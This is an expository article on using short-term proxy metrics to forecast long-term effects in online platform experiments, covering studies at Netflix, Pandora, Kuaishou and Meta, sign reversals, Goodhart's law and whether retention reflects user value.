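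The size of the test can reverse a decision. Suppose a test estimates an effect of +0.5 on the proxy and −0.15 on the north star. With 1,000 users per arm, the blend is about 0.45, above the 0.35 needed for significance, so the company launches the change. With 10,000 users per arm, the same estimates give a blend of about −0.01, so the company does not launch it. The negative north star estimate could easily be noise in the small test, but in the large one it is more than two standard errors below zero.

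Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests with 50 treatment arms, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star. About 60% of the arms significantly changed clicks, but only 25% significantly changed plays. At the typical size of 5 million users per arm, clicks had a weight of 52% in the best blend. Their weight was 100% below about 2 million users per arm and only about 10% at 25 million. Splitting the experiments barely changed the line relating clicks to plays, so shared noise was not a serious problem in tests this large. The expected gain was higher with the blend than with either metric alone, but Chou calculated it from the same 15 tests used to set the weights. Plays were also measured during the tests, so the study does not show whether the blend would improve retention months later.

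### Good decisions on average and valid claims about one drug

These methods serve a different purpose from a drug trial. A regulator must decide whether a particular drug works, and patients bear the consequences if it is wrong. A platform makes thousands of small decisions and can accept many mistakes if its users and revenue grow overall. The table uses Chou's simulation values and formulas to compare three rules for launching a change, and shows how much the two aims can differ. A false launch is the launch of a change with no effect on the north star. The total gain is the expected sum of the north star effects of all launched changes, when a typical single effect is 0.1.

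| Rule | False launch rate, 1,000 users per arm | False launch rate, 10,000 | Total gain from 100 tests, 1,000 users per arm | Total gain, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North star alone | 5% | 5% | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Proxy alone | 28% | 42% | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Blend | 28% | 27% | 2.9 | 3.3 |

A regulator could not accept the proxy alone. Its false launch rate even rises in larger tests, because they detect more changes that raise the proxy but do nothing for the north star. Yet in the small tests, relying on the proxy gains the company four times as much as relying on the north star alone, which misses most of the useful changes. The blend has a lower false launch rate than the proxy in the larger tests and a slightly higher total gain, but it would still pass more than a quarter of useless changes.

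The calculation leaves out the cost of building and maintaining a useless change. It also adds gains and losses together, which is more appropriate for a company's accounts than for the users a bad change affects.

Workshop participants recognised the same divide and wanted proxies that lead to better launch decisions, even if the forecasts are biased. They also preferred simple proxies whose movements a team can explain. However, Sigerson and colleagues note that companies often need accurate estimates of long-term effects too, for example to weigh a gain in retention against a loss of revenue.

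A platform's mistakes cancel out only while new changes resemble past ones. Once teams use a proxy to decide which changes to launch, they have a reason to look for easy ways to raise it. One participant gave the example of a company whose past tests show that engagement after seven days predicts engagement after 60. A team could raise the seven-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, and the past tests would no longer help predict engagement after 60 days.

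## How often short-term and long-term effects agree on online platforms

A company can find out how far to trust its short tests by leaving some of them running and comparing the early results with the later ones. Few companies have published such comparisons. One of the largest is *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). It covers 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 treatment arms in total, and compares a forecast made after 14 days with the result after 63.

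### Netflix's two-week forecasts

The outcome was a daily measure of members' behaviour, averaged over the first 63 days. The forecast used an autosurrogate, which is the short-term version of the outcome itself. If Yₜ is a member's value on day t, the model was

63-day average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄ + error

The weights came from either the same members' behaviour in the 63 days before the test or another test in the same part of the product. The researchers then classed each arm as significantly positive, significantly negative or not significant, first from the forecast and again from the full 63 days of data.

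| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | about 95% | share of arms that the forecast and the 63-day data put in the same class |
| Precision | 79% | of the arms the forecast would launch, the share that were significantly positive after 63 days |
| Recall | 65% | of the arms that were significantly positive after 63 days, the share the forecast would launch |

For every 100 arms that Netflix would launch after 63 days, it would launch 65 after two weeks by using the forecast. It would also launch about 17 others that had no significant effect after 63 days, but none that turned out to be significantly negative.

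The 95% is the least informative of the three figures. About 79% of the arms had no statistically significant effect after 63 days, so always guessing "not significant" would be right 79% of the time. Many of these arms may have had effects too small to detect. The 95% is also hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. The forecast classed about 86.5% of arms as not significant, so the forecast and the 63-day results must disagree on at least 7.5% of arms, which limits consistency to 92.5%.

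Some of the agreement comes from the study's design. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the forecast partly predicts numbers that Netflix has already recorded. The forecast and the 63-day result also come from the same members, so they share chance differences between arms. Shared differences of this kind make weak proxies look good in regressions across past experiments.

Zhang and colleagues take the forecasts' average error of about zero as a sign that the forecasts were unbiased. But forecasts that halved every gain and loss would also have an average error of zero if gains and losses balanced. The forecasts were less noisy than the 63-day results, so more of them should have been significant, yet fewer were. The most likely reason is that the forecasts understated the effects.

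Even so, the study gives good reason to use short tests at a company like Netflix. If short tests have a recall of 65%, Netflix would need about 54% more of them to find as many successful changes as it would with long tests. Zhang and colleagues estimate that cutting tests from two months to two weeks would allow up to 300% more. The case for short tests depends on the extra tests containing equally good ideas and costing little to run. The comparison also leaves out any harm from the 17 doubtful launches, although the successes that the forecast misses are probably the smaller ones.

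The study covers one kind of change at one subscription service. Because 63 days is a short time for habits to change, the study provides little evidence about effects after six months or a year.

### What practitioners agree on

For longer periods, the broadest source is the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues described in August 2026. Contributors included academics and staff from Google, Meta, Netflix, Pinterest, Uber, Airbnb and Booking.com. The organisers drafted propositions beforehand, and the participants spent eight hours discussing and revising them. The published propositions record what the participants agreed on, but nobody counted how often each one held across the platforms' experiments. The participants' judgement is valuable because they have seen many unpublished tests, but outsiders cannot check it.

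Most workshop participants did not think that effects commonly change sign between the short run and the long run. They suspected that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. The public evidence they cite includes the Netflix study and a 2012 report in which Microsoft researchers could not find any experiment where a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Two of the Netflix study's researchers also contributed to the workshop paper, so those two sources are not fully independent.

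Microsoft's finding is weaker than it sounds because most product changes have effects too small to be significant even once, so few experiments could have shown a reversal by that standard. Companies also tend to stop tests that start badly, so they rarely learn whether an early loss would have turned into a gain. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce, partly because companies mostly reserve long tests for their most important changes.

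Participants also agreed that the autosurrogate is often hard to improve on. A simple autosurrogate uses the early effect on daily active users to estimate the later effect, perhaps after multiplying it by a conversion factor. Most participants judged proxies by whether they led to the same decision as the long-term result, which is easier than estimating the size of the effect accurately. Sigerson and colleagues add that Netflix's high consistency limits how much a more elaborate index could improve on an autosurrogate. There is still room for improvement, however, because Netflix's forecast missed about a third of the changes worth launching.

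An autosurrogate also needs an outcome that occurs often enough to measure early. Monthly active users has no obvious one-week version, and a travel site gets too few bookings in a week, so it needs other signs that someone intends to travel. Participants expected autosurrogates to do badly for new products and radical redesigns, and for revenue on platforms that can earn more now in ways that drive users away later.

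### Changes whose effects reversed

The workshop participants said reversals are more likely in three areas. The first is changes to signals of content quality or relevance. The second is aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave. The third is pricing tests in which the delay between booking and stay distorts the early results.

The four best-known cases concern content quality. Two appear in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), an account of an earlier industry workshop. The other two are among the examples that Sigerson and colleagues collected.

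| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only the more relevant notifications | time spent fell | after a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removed some quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users | after one month, the number of posts seen was up by about 0.4% | after two years, overall activity was lower |
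| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | after three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5% | by three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | people put more effort into rewording their searches | people came back less often |

In the notification and YouTube cases, the effect on a single metric reversed over time, so an autosurrogate would have failed. A company that ended its test after three weeks would have rejected a change that increased watch time in the long run. In the Bing case, by contrast, two metrics moved in opposite directions. A company that counted searches as a sign of success would have taken the worse search results for an improvement, while one that measured return visits would eventually have noticed the problem.

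The evidence behind the table is thin. The notification result comes from a blog post by Meta's analysts. Facebook's one-month figure comes from an internal document, and its two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. YouTube's figures come from an engineer's account in a 2017 business book. Cunningham and colleagues don't give a size or margin of error for any of the later effects. Facebook may also have changed its filters during the two years. If so, the later comparison reflects those changes as well as the initial removal of filters.

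Still, the cases show the same pattern. Sign reversals may be rare among all the tests a platform runs, many of which adjust buttons or layouts, but they matter more for recommender systems than that rarity suggests. A ranking change often alters how much sensational or low-quality material people see, and the participants expected reversals from changes of this kind.

### Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment

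The most detailed public record of an effect developing over time comes from Pandora, an American internet radio service that plays advertisements to its non-paying listeners. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed an experiment on almost 35 million listeners that ran from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups were assigned three, four or six advertising breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 advertisements per break. Listeners stayed in the same group throughout. Pandora could not always find an advertiser for a slot, so the average number of advertisements heard ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 an hour across the groups.

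In the final month, each extra advertisement per hour reduced listening time by 2.1% (95% confidence interval 1.9% to 2.3%). A 1% increase in the number of advertisements cut listening by about 0.02% at the start and 0.07% by the end, and the effect had mostly levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. A test of a month or two would have got the direction right but could have understated the loss by a factor of three, which matters to a company weighing lost listeners against advertising revenue.

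The loss came mainly from people opening the app less often. Goli and colleagues attribute about 40% of it to people who stopped listening altogether, 42% to people who listened on fewer days, and 18% to shorter listening on the days people used the service. They suggest that something else, such as the length of a commute, often determines how long people listen once they start.

After about six months, each extra advertisement had already reduced the share of people still listening by 0.46% and total listening by 0.97%. But it reduced hours per active day by an estimated 0.04%, with a standard error of 0.08%. An analyst who looked only at how long people listened on the days they visited would have concluded that the advertisements did no harm.

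*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment that varied the number of advertisements for more than seven million users over 18 months. As in the earlier experiment, the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, but the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months. How long a test should run therefore depends on the outcome being measured as well as the change being tested.

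Goli and colleagues also examined whether Pandora could have learned all this from its ordinary records. They took the 18 million listeners in the control group, who heard different numbers of advertisements because advertisers wanted to reach some people more than others. They then applied several standard methods to these data and compared the answers with the experiment:

| Method | Effect of one extra advertisement per hour on listening time | Effect on the share of listeners who subscribe |
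|---|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% | +0.15 percentage points |
| Simple regression | −3.5% | −0.10 points |
| Regression with controls for age, postcode and earlier listening | −6.3% | −0.15 points |
| Instrumental variable based on advertisers' demand for each age group and area | −11.5% | not estimated |

All the observational methods exaggerated the effect on listening, and the more sophisticated ones were further off. One probable reason is that Pandora limits how often a person can hear the same advertisement. People who listen for many hours use up the advertisements available to them and then hear fewer per hour. Heavy listening therefore lowers the advertising rate, and the regression estimate wrongly includes this as an effect of advertising on listening.

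The observational methods produced estimates with the wrong sign for the effect of advertisements on subscriptions. In the experiment, more advertisements led more people to pay for the ad-free version. In the observational data, people who heard more advertisements were less likely to subscribe, and adding controls made the error larger. An analyst could easily have attributed this result to advertisements putting people off the whole service.

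Sigerson and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason to expect bias in surrogate indices learned from logs, but it supports that conclusion only indirectly. Goli and colleagues estimated how a treatment affects an outcome, whereas a surrogate index depends on how early behaviour predicts later behaviour. Still, an analyst building an index has to adjust for the same kinds of recorded traits, and those adjustments failed in Goli and colleagues' study even with 18 million people and detailed histories.

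### Why effects drift

Some effects shrink as people lose interest in something new, which is called the novelty effect. Pinterest tested a badge, a small marker on an app's icon that shows something is waiting for the user. Daily active users rose by 7% soon after the test began, but the gain later fell to 2.5%. Workshop participants agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed about how often they would change a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of every test.

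Other effects grow because people need time to notice a change or learn to use it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, use the term "primacy effect" for benefits of a new feature that appear only after people become familiar with it. Pandora's listeners had to notice the additional advertisements before their habits changed.

Retention responds especially slowly, since people seldom abandon a service the first time it disappoints them. Participants from social networks estimated that the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size. Google has found that the effects of showing more advertisements roughly follow an exponential curve, rising steeply at first and then levelling off. If the effect on daily users has the same shape and a half-life of 30 days, then on day t it has reached a share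 of its final size equal to

1 − 2^(−t/30)

This comes to 15% on day 7, 28% on day 14, 77% on day 63 and 98% on day 180. A company could multiply the day-7 effect by 6.7 to estimate the final one, but this would also make the margin of error 6.7 times as wide. The same factor would be badly wrong for a change like Pinterest's badge, whose effect shrinks. A conversion factor is therefore useful only among changes whose effects develop similarly.

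A fast gain and a slow loss can together produce a reversal. In an invented example, a platform stops filtering clickbait. People immediately do 2% more on each visit, but they gradually lose trust in what they are shown, and visits eventually fall by 3% with a half-life of 30 days:

| | Day 7 | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity per visit | +2% | +2% | +2% | +2% |
| Number of visits | −0.4% | −1.5% | −2.3% | −3.0% |
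| Total activity | +1.5% | +0.5% | −0.3% | −1.0% |

Total activity falls below normal after about six and a half weeks. But its average over the first 63 days is still about half a percent above normal, so a study with Netflix's design would count the short-term and long-term results as agreeing. An analyst who tracked visits separately could see the problem in the first week, if the test was large enough to detect a 0.4% drop.

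The mix of users also changes over time. A one-week test includes only people who use the platform that week, and very active users are the most likely to do so. Someone who opens the app every two months will probably be missed, although the change being tested may affect whether that person ever returns. A short test also misses people who join after it ends, though they are part of the long-term population. Pandora dealt with this by assigning new listeners to groups as they signed up.

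### Changes that stay in place

A new ranking goes on affecting people after the test has measured the proxy, so a permanent launch breaks the surrogacy assumption. Huang and colleagues clarify the problem by separating two effects on the outcome Y at some distant time:

- effect of a temporary change = E[Y(on during the test, off afterwards)] − E[Y(off throughout)]
- effect of a permanent change = E[Y(on throughout)] − E[Y(off throughout)]

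A standard surrogate index estimates the effect of a temporary change, because its weights come from people who behaved in a certain way for a week and then kept using the ordinary product. This suits a job training course, which ends before most of its effects appear. But a company launching a new ranking wants to know the effect of a permanent change.

The effect that remains after a test ends can differ greatly from the effect of keeping the change in place. The effects of the podcast test that Holtz and colleagues studied faded soon after it ended, so a forecast of what remained would have been close to zero. That forecast would be of little use for predicting what happens if Spotify keeps the recommendations.

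Suppose that a new ranking raises visits by 1% in any week when it is on, and that half of each week's gain carries over into the next week through habit. The gain in visits, in percent, is then

gain this week = direct effect + 0.5 × gain last week

where the direct effect is 1 while the ranking is on and 0 otherwise:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking stays on | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2.00 |
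| Ranking on in week 1 only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

With one week of data, a surrogate index that had learned the carryover correctly would forecast no effect after six months, but the actual gain from keeping the ranking is 2%. This could also help explain why Netflix's forecasts seem to have understated effects, because some of their weights came from periods before the test, when none of the new algorithms was running.

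Longitudinal methods try to estimate both parts of the process. Huang and colleagues measure the surrogates repeatedly during the test. They use these data to learn how a person's surrogates at one time, together with the version of the product the person is using, lead to the surrogates at a later time. They then apply this step again and again to project the surrogates beyond the end of the test. In place of the ordinary surrogacy assumption, they assume that for any chosen time t and later time t′,

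(Yₜ′, Sₜ′) is independent of Z₁, …, Zₜ, given Sₜ and X

Here Z₁, …, Zₜ record whether the person had the new version in each period so far. The assumption allows the change to keep having effects after time t, and requires only that the surrogates at t capture all of its effects up to t. Other researchers use a similar idea, called a Markov structure, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the current treatment.

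In the invented example, an analyst with two weeks of data would see gains of 1% and 1.5%. The second gain is 0.5 points higher than the direct effect of 1%, so half of the first week's gain must have carried over, and the long-term gain is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2%. But small errors grow as the analyst repeats the step. If chance had made the second gain look like 1.7%, the estimated carryover would be 0.7 and the forecast 3.3%.

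Huang and colleagues tested their method on two long experiments at the Chinese messaging service WeChat, each with more than a million users. They held back the data from later periods, forecast the effects in those periods, and compared the forecasts with the observed effects. Their forecasts had 59.8% less bias on average than those from two simpler methods, one of which assumes that the effect stays constant. The mean squared error, which includes both bias and random error, was no higher. This is encouraging, but individual forecasts may not be more accurate, because the random error may have grown.

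The method would probably not have prevented Facebook's clickbait problem. If people are losing trust but still clicking and visiting as often, a projection from their clicks and visits will look good. The platform would need a surrogate that detects the loss of trust early, such as a survey question. The projection also assumes people will respond in month six as they did in week two, which is doubtful because novelty wears off and people learn from experience.

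A company can also use past experiments to get around this problem. If it kept each change running until it measured the long-term outcome, the relation between early and late effects already includes what the changes did in the meantime. The same is true of blood-pressure trials, where patients keep taking the tablets after doctors measure the first fall in pressure. The company can then forecast the effect of a new permanent change without modelling each step, as long as the new change keeps acting the way the old ones did.

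Even a long experiment may not hold the treatment fixed. Engineers refine a new design while the test is running, and a recommender that retrains on its users' behaviour changes on its own. After a year, the difference between the two groups reflects a sequence of versions. According to Sigerson and colleagues, estimating the effect of the final version alone from such a test is an open problem.

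## Training a recommender on a proxy metric, and whether return visits are the right goal

A company that trusts a proxy metric may do more than check it at the end of a test. It may also set the metric as a target for its teams or train its recommender to raise it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which platforms use metrics as objectives:

| Level | Typical metric |
|---|---|
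| Company goal | daily active users |
| Team goal over 6 to 12 months | difference in daily active users between people with the new features and a holdout group without them |
| Launch decision after one or two weeks | effect on clicks in an A/B test |
| Ranking formula | predicted chance that a user will click on an item |

A team deciding what to launch chooses only among changes that engineers have thought of, while a ranking formula selects from a huge number of items every time someone opens the app. The more options a system has, the more likely it is to find some that raise the proxy without improving the long-term outcome.

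### Goodhart's law

This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) gives the usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, that is too strong, since many targets remain useful. More precisely, a relation between a measure and a goal that was learned while nobody was trying to raise the measure may not hold once somebody tries.

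A proxy that tracks true value across all items can still fail among the items a system picks, because the system picks those with the highest scores. In an invented example, a platform has 1,000 videos. For 990 of them, the proxy score equals the video's true value to viewers, and these values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The other ten are clickbait, with a score of 120 and a true value of −20. The correlation between score and value across all the videos is 0.89, but a system that picks the ten highest-scoring videos picks only clickbait.

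| Videos the platform shows | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 51 | 49 |
| The 100 with the highest scores | 98 | 84 |
| The 20 with the highest scores | 110 | 40 |
| The 10 with the highest scores | 120 | −20 |

Selecting by score helps at first but later does harm, even as the average score keeps rising. The harm would be hard to predict from records of past users, because hardly any of them saw a feed of only clickbait.

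How bad the problem gets depends on how common very large errors are. If M is the measure and G is the goal, the error is M − G. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the errors follow a normal distribution, selecting more strictly for high M weakens the correlation between M and G only slowly. When extreme errors are more common, as in a power-law distribution, the correlation can become negative, so that raising M further reduces G.

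*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the same pattern in systems that learn from rewards. As a system optimises a proxy reward harder, the true reward can rise to a peak and then fall. In YouTube's diversity tests, daily users similarly peaked at a moderate setting. A company could avoid the decline by stopping at the peak, but it has to measure the true outcome to find the peak.

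### The seven-day notification

A team can also break the relation by raising the measure in a new way. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform that sends everyone a notification every seven days.

Suppose that in the platform's records, 60% of people who were active on day 7 were also active on day 60, compared with 20% of the rest. The notification brings back 100 extra people per 1,000 on day 7 but doesn't change their habits. No notification goes out on day 60, since the nearest ones are on days 56 and 63.

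| | Control | Notification every seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Active on day 7 | 400 people, 240 active on day 60 | 500 people, 260 active on day 60 |
| Not active on day 7 | 600 people, 120 active on day 60 | 500 people, 100 active on day 60 |
| Total active on day 60 | 360 | 360 |

The forecast from the old percentages is 400 active people on day 60, a gain of 40, but the actual gain is zero. The surrogacy assumption fails because, among people active on day 7, 60% of the control group are active on day 60, compared with only 52% of those who got the notification. Comparability also fails because, in the two groups combined, 56% of the people active on day 7 are active on day 60, compared with 60% in the records.

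The A/B test correctly measures the rise in day-7 activity, so randomisation does not reveal the mistake. The forecast's confidence interval may not reveal it either. Sigerson and colleagues warn that these intervals are often narrow and leave out errors from false assumptions.

### Drugs designed to move a biomarker

Drug developers run a similar risk when they look for a compound that changes a biomarker. Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol and the drugs in CAST suppressed premature heartbeats, yet patients who took them did worse. In both cases, the drugs changed the biomarker through a different mechanism from whatever had made it vary between patients in the earlier studies.

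A recommender can be harder to validate than a drug because it can keep learning after the company has finished testing it, while a tablet's ingredients stay the same after the trial. If the recommender continues to train on its reward, it may find new ways to increase that reward.

### Safeguards

Using several proxies makes some tricks easier to detect. *The Problem with Metrics* recommends combining a set of metrics with qualitative accounts, such as what users tell interviewers. In the notification example, activity on day 10 would have stayed the same, which should have made the team suspicious. However, if the company adds its metrics together into one reward, the recommender can make up for a loss on one metric with a gain on another.

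Companies can also re-estimate the relation between proxy and outcome. Sigerson and colleagues note that an index learned from old notification tests can go out of date as teams try different kinds of notification. Re-estimation needs recent tests that ran long enough to record the outcome, so the updated estimate always lags behind the newest tactics.

A holdout group lets a company check the combined effect of many launches. Suppose a team launches 20 changes in a year and predicts from its proxy metric that each will raise retention by 0.1%. If the effects add up, retention should be about 2% higher among everyone else than in the holdout group. If the difference is only 0.5%, the forecasts were four times too high overall. The comparison does not show which launches fell short of their forecasts, so the company also needs long tests of single changes.

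Workshop participants agreed that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long tests, and that even a few are very informative. They also acknowledged the drawbacks, which include maintaining old versions of the product and withholding improvements from some users. Changes that raise the proxy in an unfamiliar way are especially good candidates for long tests, since past experiments provide the least evidence about them.

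A company can also use a proxy to estimate long-term outcomes that have not yet arrived, then correct those estimates as the real outcomes come in. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) distinguishes this approach from methods that replace the long-term outcome with a proxy.

### Training on return visits directly

Another option is to reward the recommender for return visits themselves. *Returning is Believing* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) was an early paper to advocate optimising recommendations for users' returns as well as their clicks. Later, in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a system to shorten the time until people reopen the Chinese video app Kuaishou, where it has run at full scale.

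Kuaishou's ranking formula combines predictions of eight reactions to each video, such as watch time, likes and comments. The system learns what weight to give each prediction for a particular user at a particular moment. If T₁ is the gap between the end of this visit and the start of the next, T₂ the gap after that, and so on, it tries to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where γ is 0.95, so later gaps count for less.

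Cai and colleagues faced three problems. Outside events affect when people return, so the researchers divided each gap between visits by a predicted gap. Very active users return quickly whatever they see, so the researchers trained separate versions for more and less active users. The reward arrives hours or days late, so they added immediate rewards for watch time, likes and similar reactions, which brought proxies back into the training.

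They first tested the method in a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs:

| Method | Average time before return | Next-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| Standard search for good weights | 2.04 days | 58.7% |
| Training on the next gap only | 2.00 days | 59.6% |
| Training on later gaps as well | 1.96 days | 60.1% |
| Full method | 1.89 days | 61.8% |

The simulator learned to predict when people return from logs of past behaviour, so any confounding in those logs may have affected these results. The live experiments are better evidence because Cai and colleagues randomly split users between the full method and the standard search. They report that the full method significantly improved retention, and Kuaishou then launched it.

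This method still does not train on retention over six months. With γ at 0.95, the gap after the fifteenth visit counts about half as much as the gap after the first, so for someone who opens the app three times a day, the weight halves in about five days. A quick return is therefore another proxy for the long-term outcome, though a closer one than a click.

It is also hard to know which return visits a recommendation caused. Jiang and colleagues point out that users can return because of notifications or changes in what they want. A system that controlled notifications as well as rankings could shorten the gaps between visits by sending more notifications. This would give the company more return visits without necessarily making its users better off.

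### Whether return visits benefit users

Unlike a clinical endpoint, retention matters first to the company, which earns money from visits or subscriptions. In Google's 2022 study, Wang and colleagues wrote that researchers were still working out how to define good long-term user experience, and they treated return visits as only one aspect of it.

The case for retention is that people tend to return to what serves them. Reopening an app the next day looks like a more considered choice than clicking on a headline, which can be an impulse. In Lawfare, a US online publication, people with long experience of large platforms argue that companies that want to last must think about more than engagement. They have an interest in that conclusion, but the Facebook and YouTube reversals support it, since limiting low-quality material eventually increased activity.

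But people also return out of habit, because they find it hard to stop, or because their friends use no other service. Suppose a group of users makes 500 visits a week that they are glad of and 300 that they regret. A new ranking changes them to 550 and 200. The users are better off, but total visits fall from 800 to 750, so a company that judges the ranking by visits would reject it.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines value by people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences. It treats widespread regret or loss of self-control as a sign that a platform is failing its users. By this standard, retention is itself a surrogate, so evidence is needed that changes which increase it also make users better off.

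### Engagement and what people say they want

Experiments show that engagement can rise a great deal without people valuing what they see much more. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison at Twitter in which people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day than people with the usual feed, which was ranked mainly by predicted engagement.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, asked 806 Twitter users about the top ten posts from an engagement-based feed and the top ten from a chronological feed. Users wanted posts like those in the engagement-based feed only slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, and for political posts they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. The engagement-based feed also contained angrier posts and made people feel worse about their political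 opponents.

These answers concern single posts, so they do not show whether people were glad to have opened Twitter. Stated preferences also have drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The re-ranking used only about 20 posts per person, so a larger pool might give a different result.

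Several studies from 2026 compared engagement with stated preference more directly. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news posts into the feeds they wanted. These feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) built feeds from interviews about what people wanted to see. Participants preferred these feeds 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. When people instead specified their preferences through a structured manual process, the split was nearly even, at 33% to 28%, so the way a platform asks about preferences also matters.

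People sometimes act on what they say they want. In *Compass* (2026), users listed what they wanted to see more of or avoid. They spent a larger share of their watch time on the content they had asked for than users of a baseline feed did, partly because their feeds contained more of it. The baseline feeds also moved towards people's stated preferences over the study, so the two approaches may differ less after long use.

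Different forms of engagement can also disagree. *CLEAR* (2026) compared Instagram videos that matched viewers' declared interests with other recommendations to the same group of viewers:

| Measure | Videos matching declared interests, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Like rate | 11.55% against 9.90% |
| Ratio of positive to negative feedback through content controls | 6.44 against 2.95 |
| Share skipped within three seconds | 1.6 percentage points higher |
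| Viewing time each time a video appeared | 10% lower |

A recommender trained on viewing time would tend to show fewer of these videos, while one trained on likes would tend to show more. Nobody assigned the videos at random, so they may have differed in other ways, such as length.

### Surveys as a signal for ranking

Platforms can ask users about individual items, train a model to predict the answers, and use the predictions in ranking. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop did this. The predictions are often poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. People also answer differently depending on whether a survey asks if a post makes them angry or if it would make others angry.

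Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, tested how three survey questions relate to return visits. The researchers, all at Meta, collected about 200,000 answers in 18 countries. They then checked whether each question improved a model that predicted, from behaviour and user traits, who would return the next day. The table gives the AUC, the measure of prediction used in Google's 2022 study:

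| Information in the model | All users | Users with little recorded activity |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answers | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Adding "How likely are you to return for more posts like this?" | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Adding "Was this video worth your time?" | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Adding "Does this video match your interests?" | 0.838 | 0.635 |

*(The questions are shortened.)*

Only the question about returning significantly improved the predictions. This shows that next-day retention is a poor guide to whether people think they spent their time well. A video that was worth someone's time could still make that person more likely to return over a longer period, since one video seldom decides what anyone does the next day. People answering the question about returning are predicting their own behaviour, so someone who opens the app out of habit can truthfully answer "very likely" and still regret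 opening it.

When Bakhshi and colleagues used predicted answers to this question in ranking, sessions per user rose by 0.03% over 14 days, with a margin of error of 0.026. Negative feedback fell by about 1.5%. They acknowledge that a test this short cannot establish long-term value to users.

Meta also uses predicted answers to the question about interests to rank Facebook's short videos. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that Meta's earlier rules identified interests with 48.3% precision, and the new model with 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and retention improved. Meta trained the model to predict the same survey ratings, so Goodhart's law applies to them too, which makes their rise weaker evidence. The rise in retention is independent of the survey, but it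 cannot show that retention is good for users.

### Regret, well-being and the size of the experiments

The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers user controls, such as settings for what to see, the most reliable evidence of long-term preferences. But Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms only a few percent of users change such settings, apart from choosing whom to follow. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the option on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. We therefore cannot infer that people who don't use a control are happy with what they have.

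The institute also recommends outside surveys of regret to check whether a platform serves its users' long-term preferences. A general survey can show that many people regret their visits, but to learn which ranking changes are responsible, a company would have to ask people in both arms of an experiment about regret.

Such effects are hard to detect. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the sample-size formula for clinical trials, detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,400 survey answers in each arm, and detecting an effect of 0.01 takes 160,000. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare a major ranking change with a six-month holdout group and found no difference in well-being. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey would probably have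 detected an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations or more.

The most extensive public experiment of this kind, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. It used a browser extension to change the feeds of people who visited these sites on a computer. The study lasted six months and had 9,386 participants, including a control group. Four of the rankings aimed to reduce political hostility, for example by promoting posts that both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added posts from news organisations to increase people's knowledge of the news.

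| Outcome, averaged over the five rankings | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hostility between political sides | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Quality of experiences that users reported | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Well-being | no significant effect |

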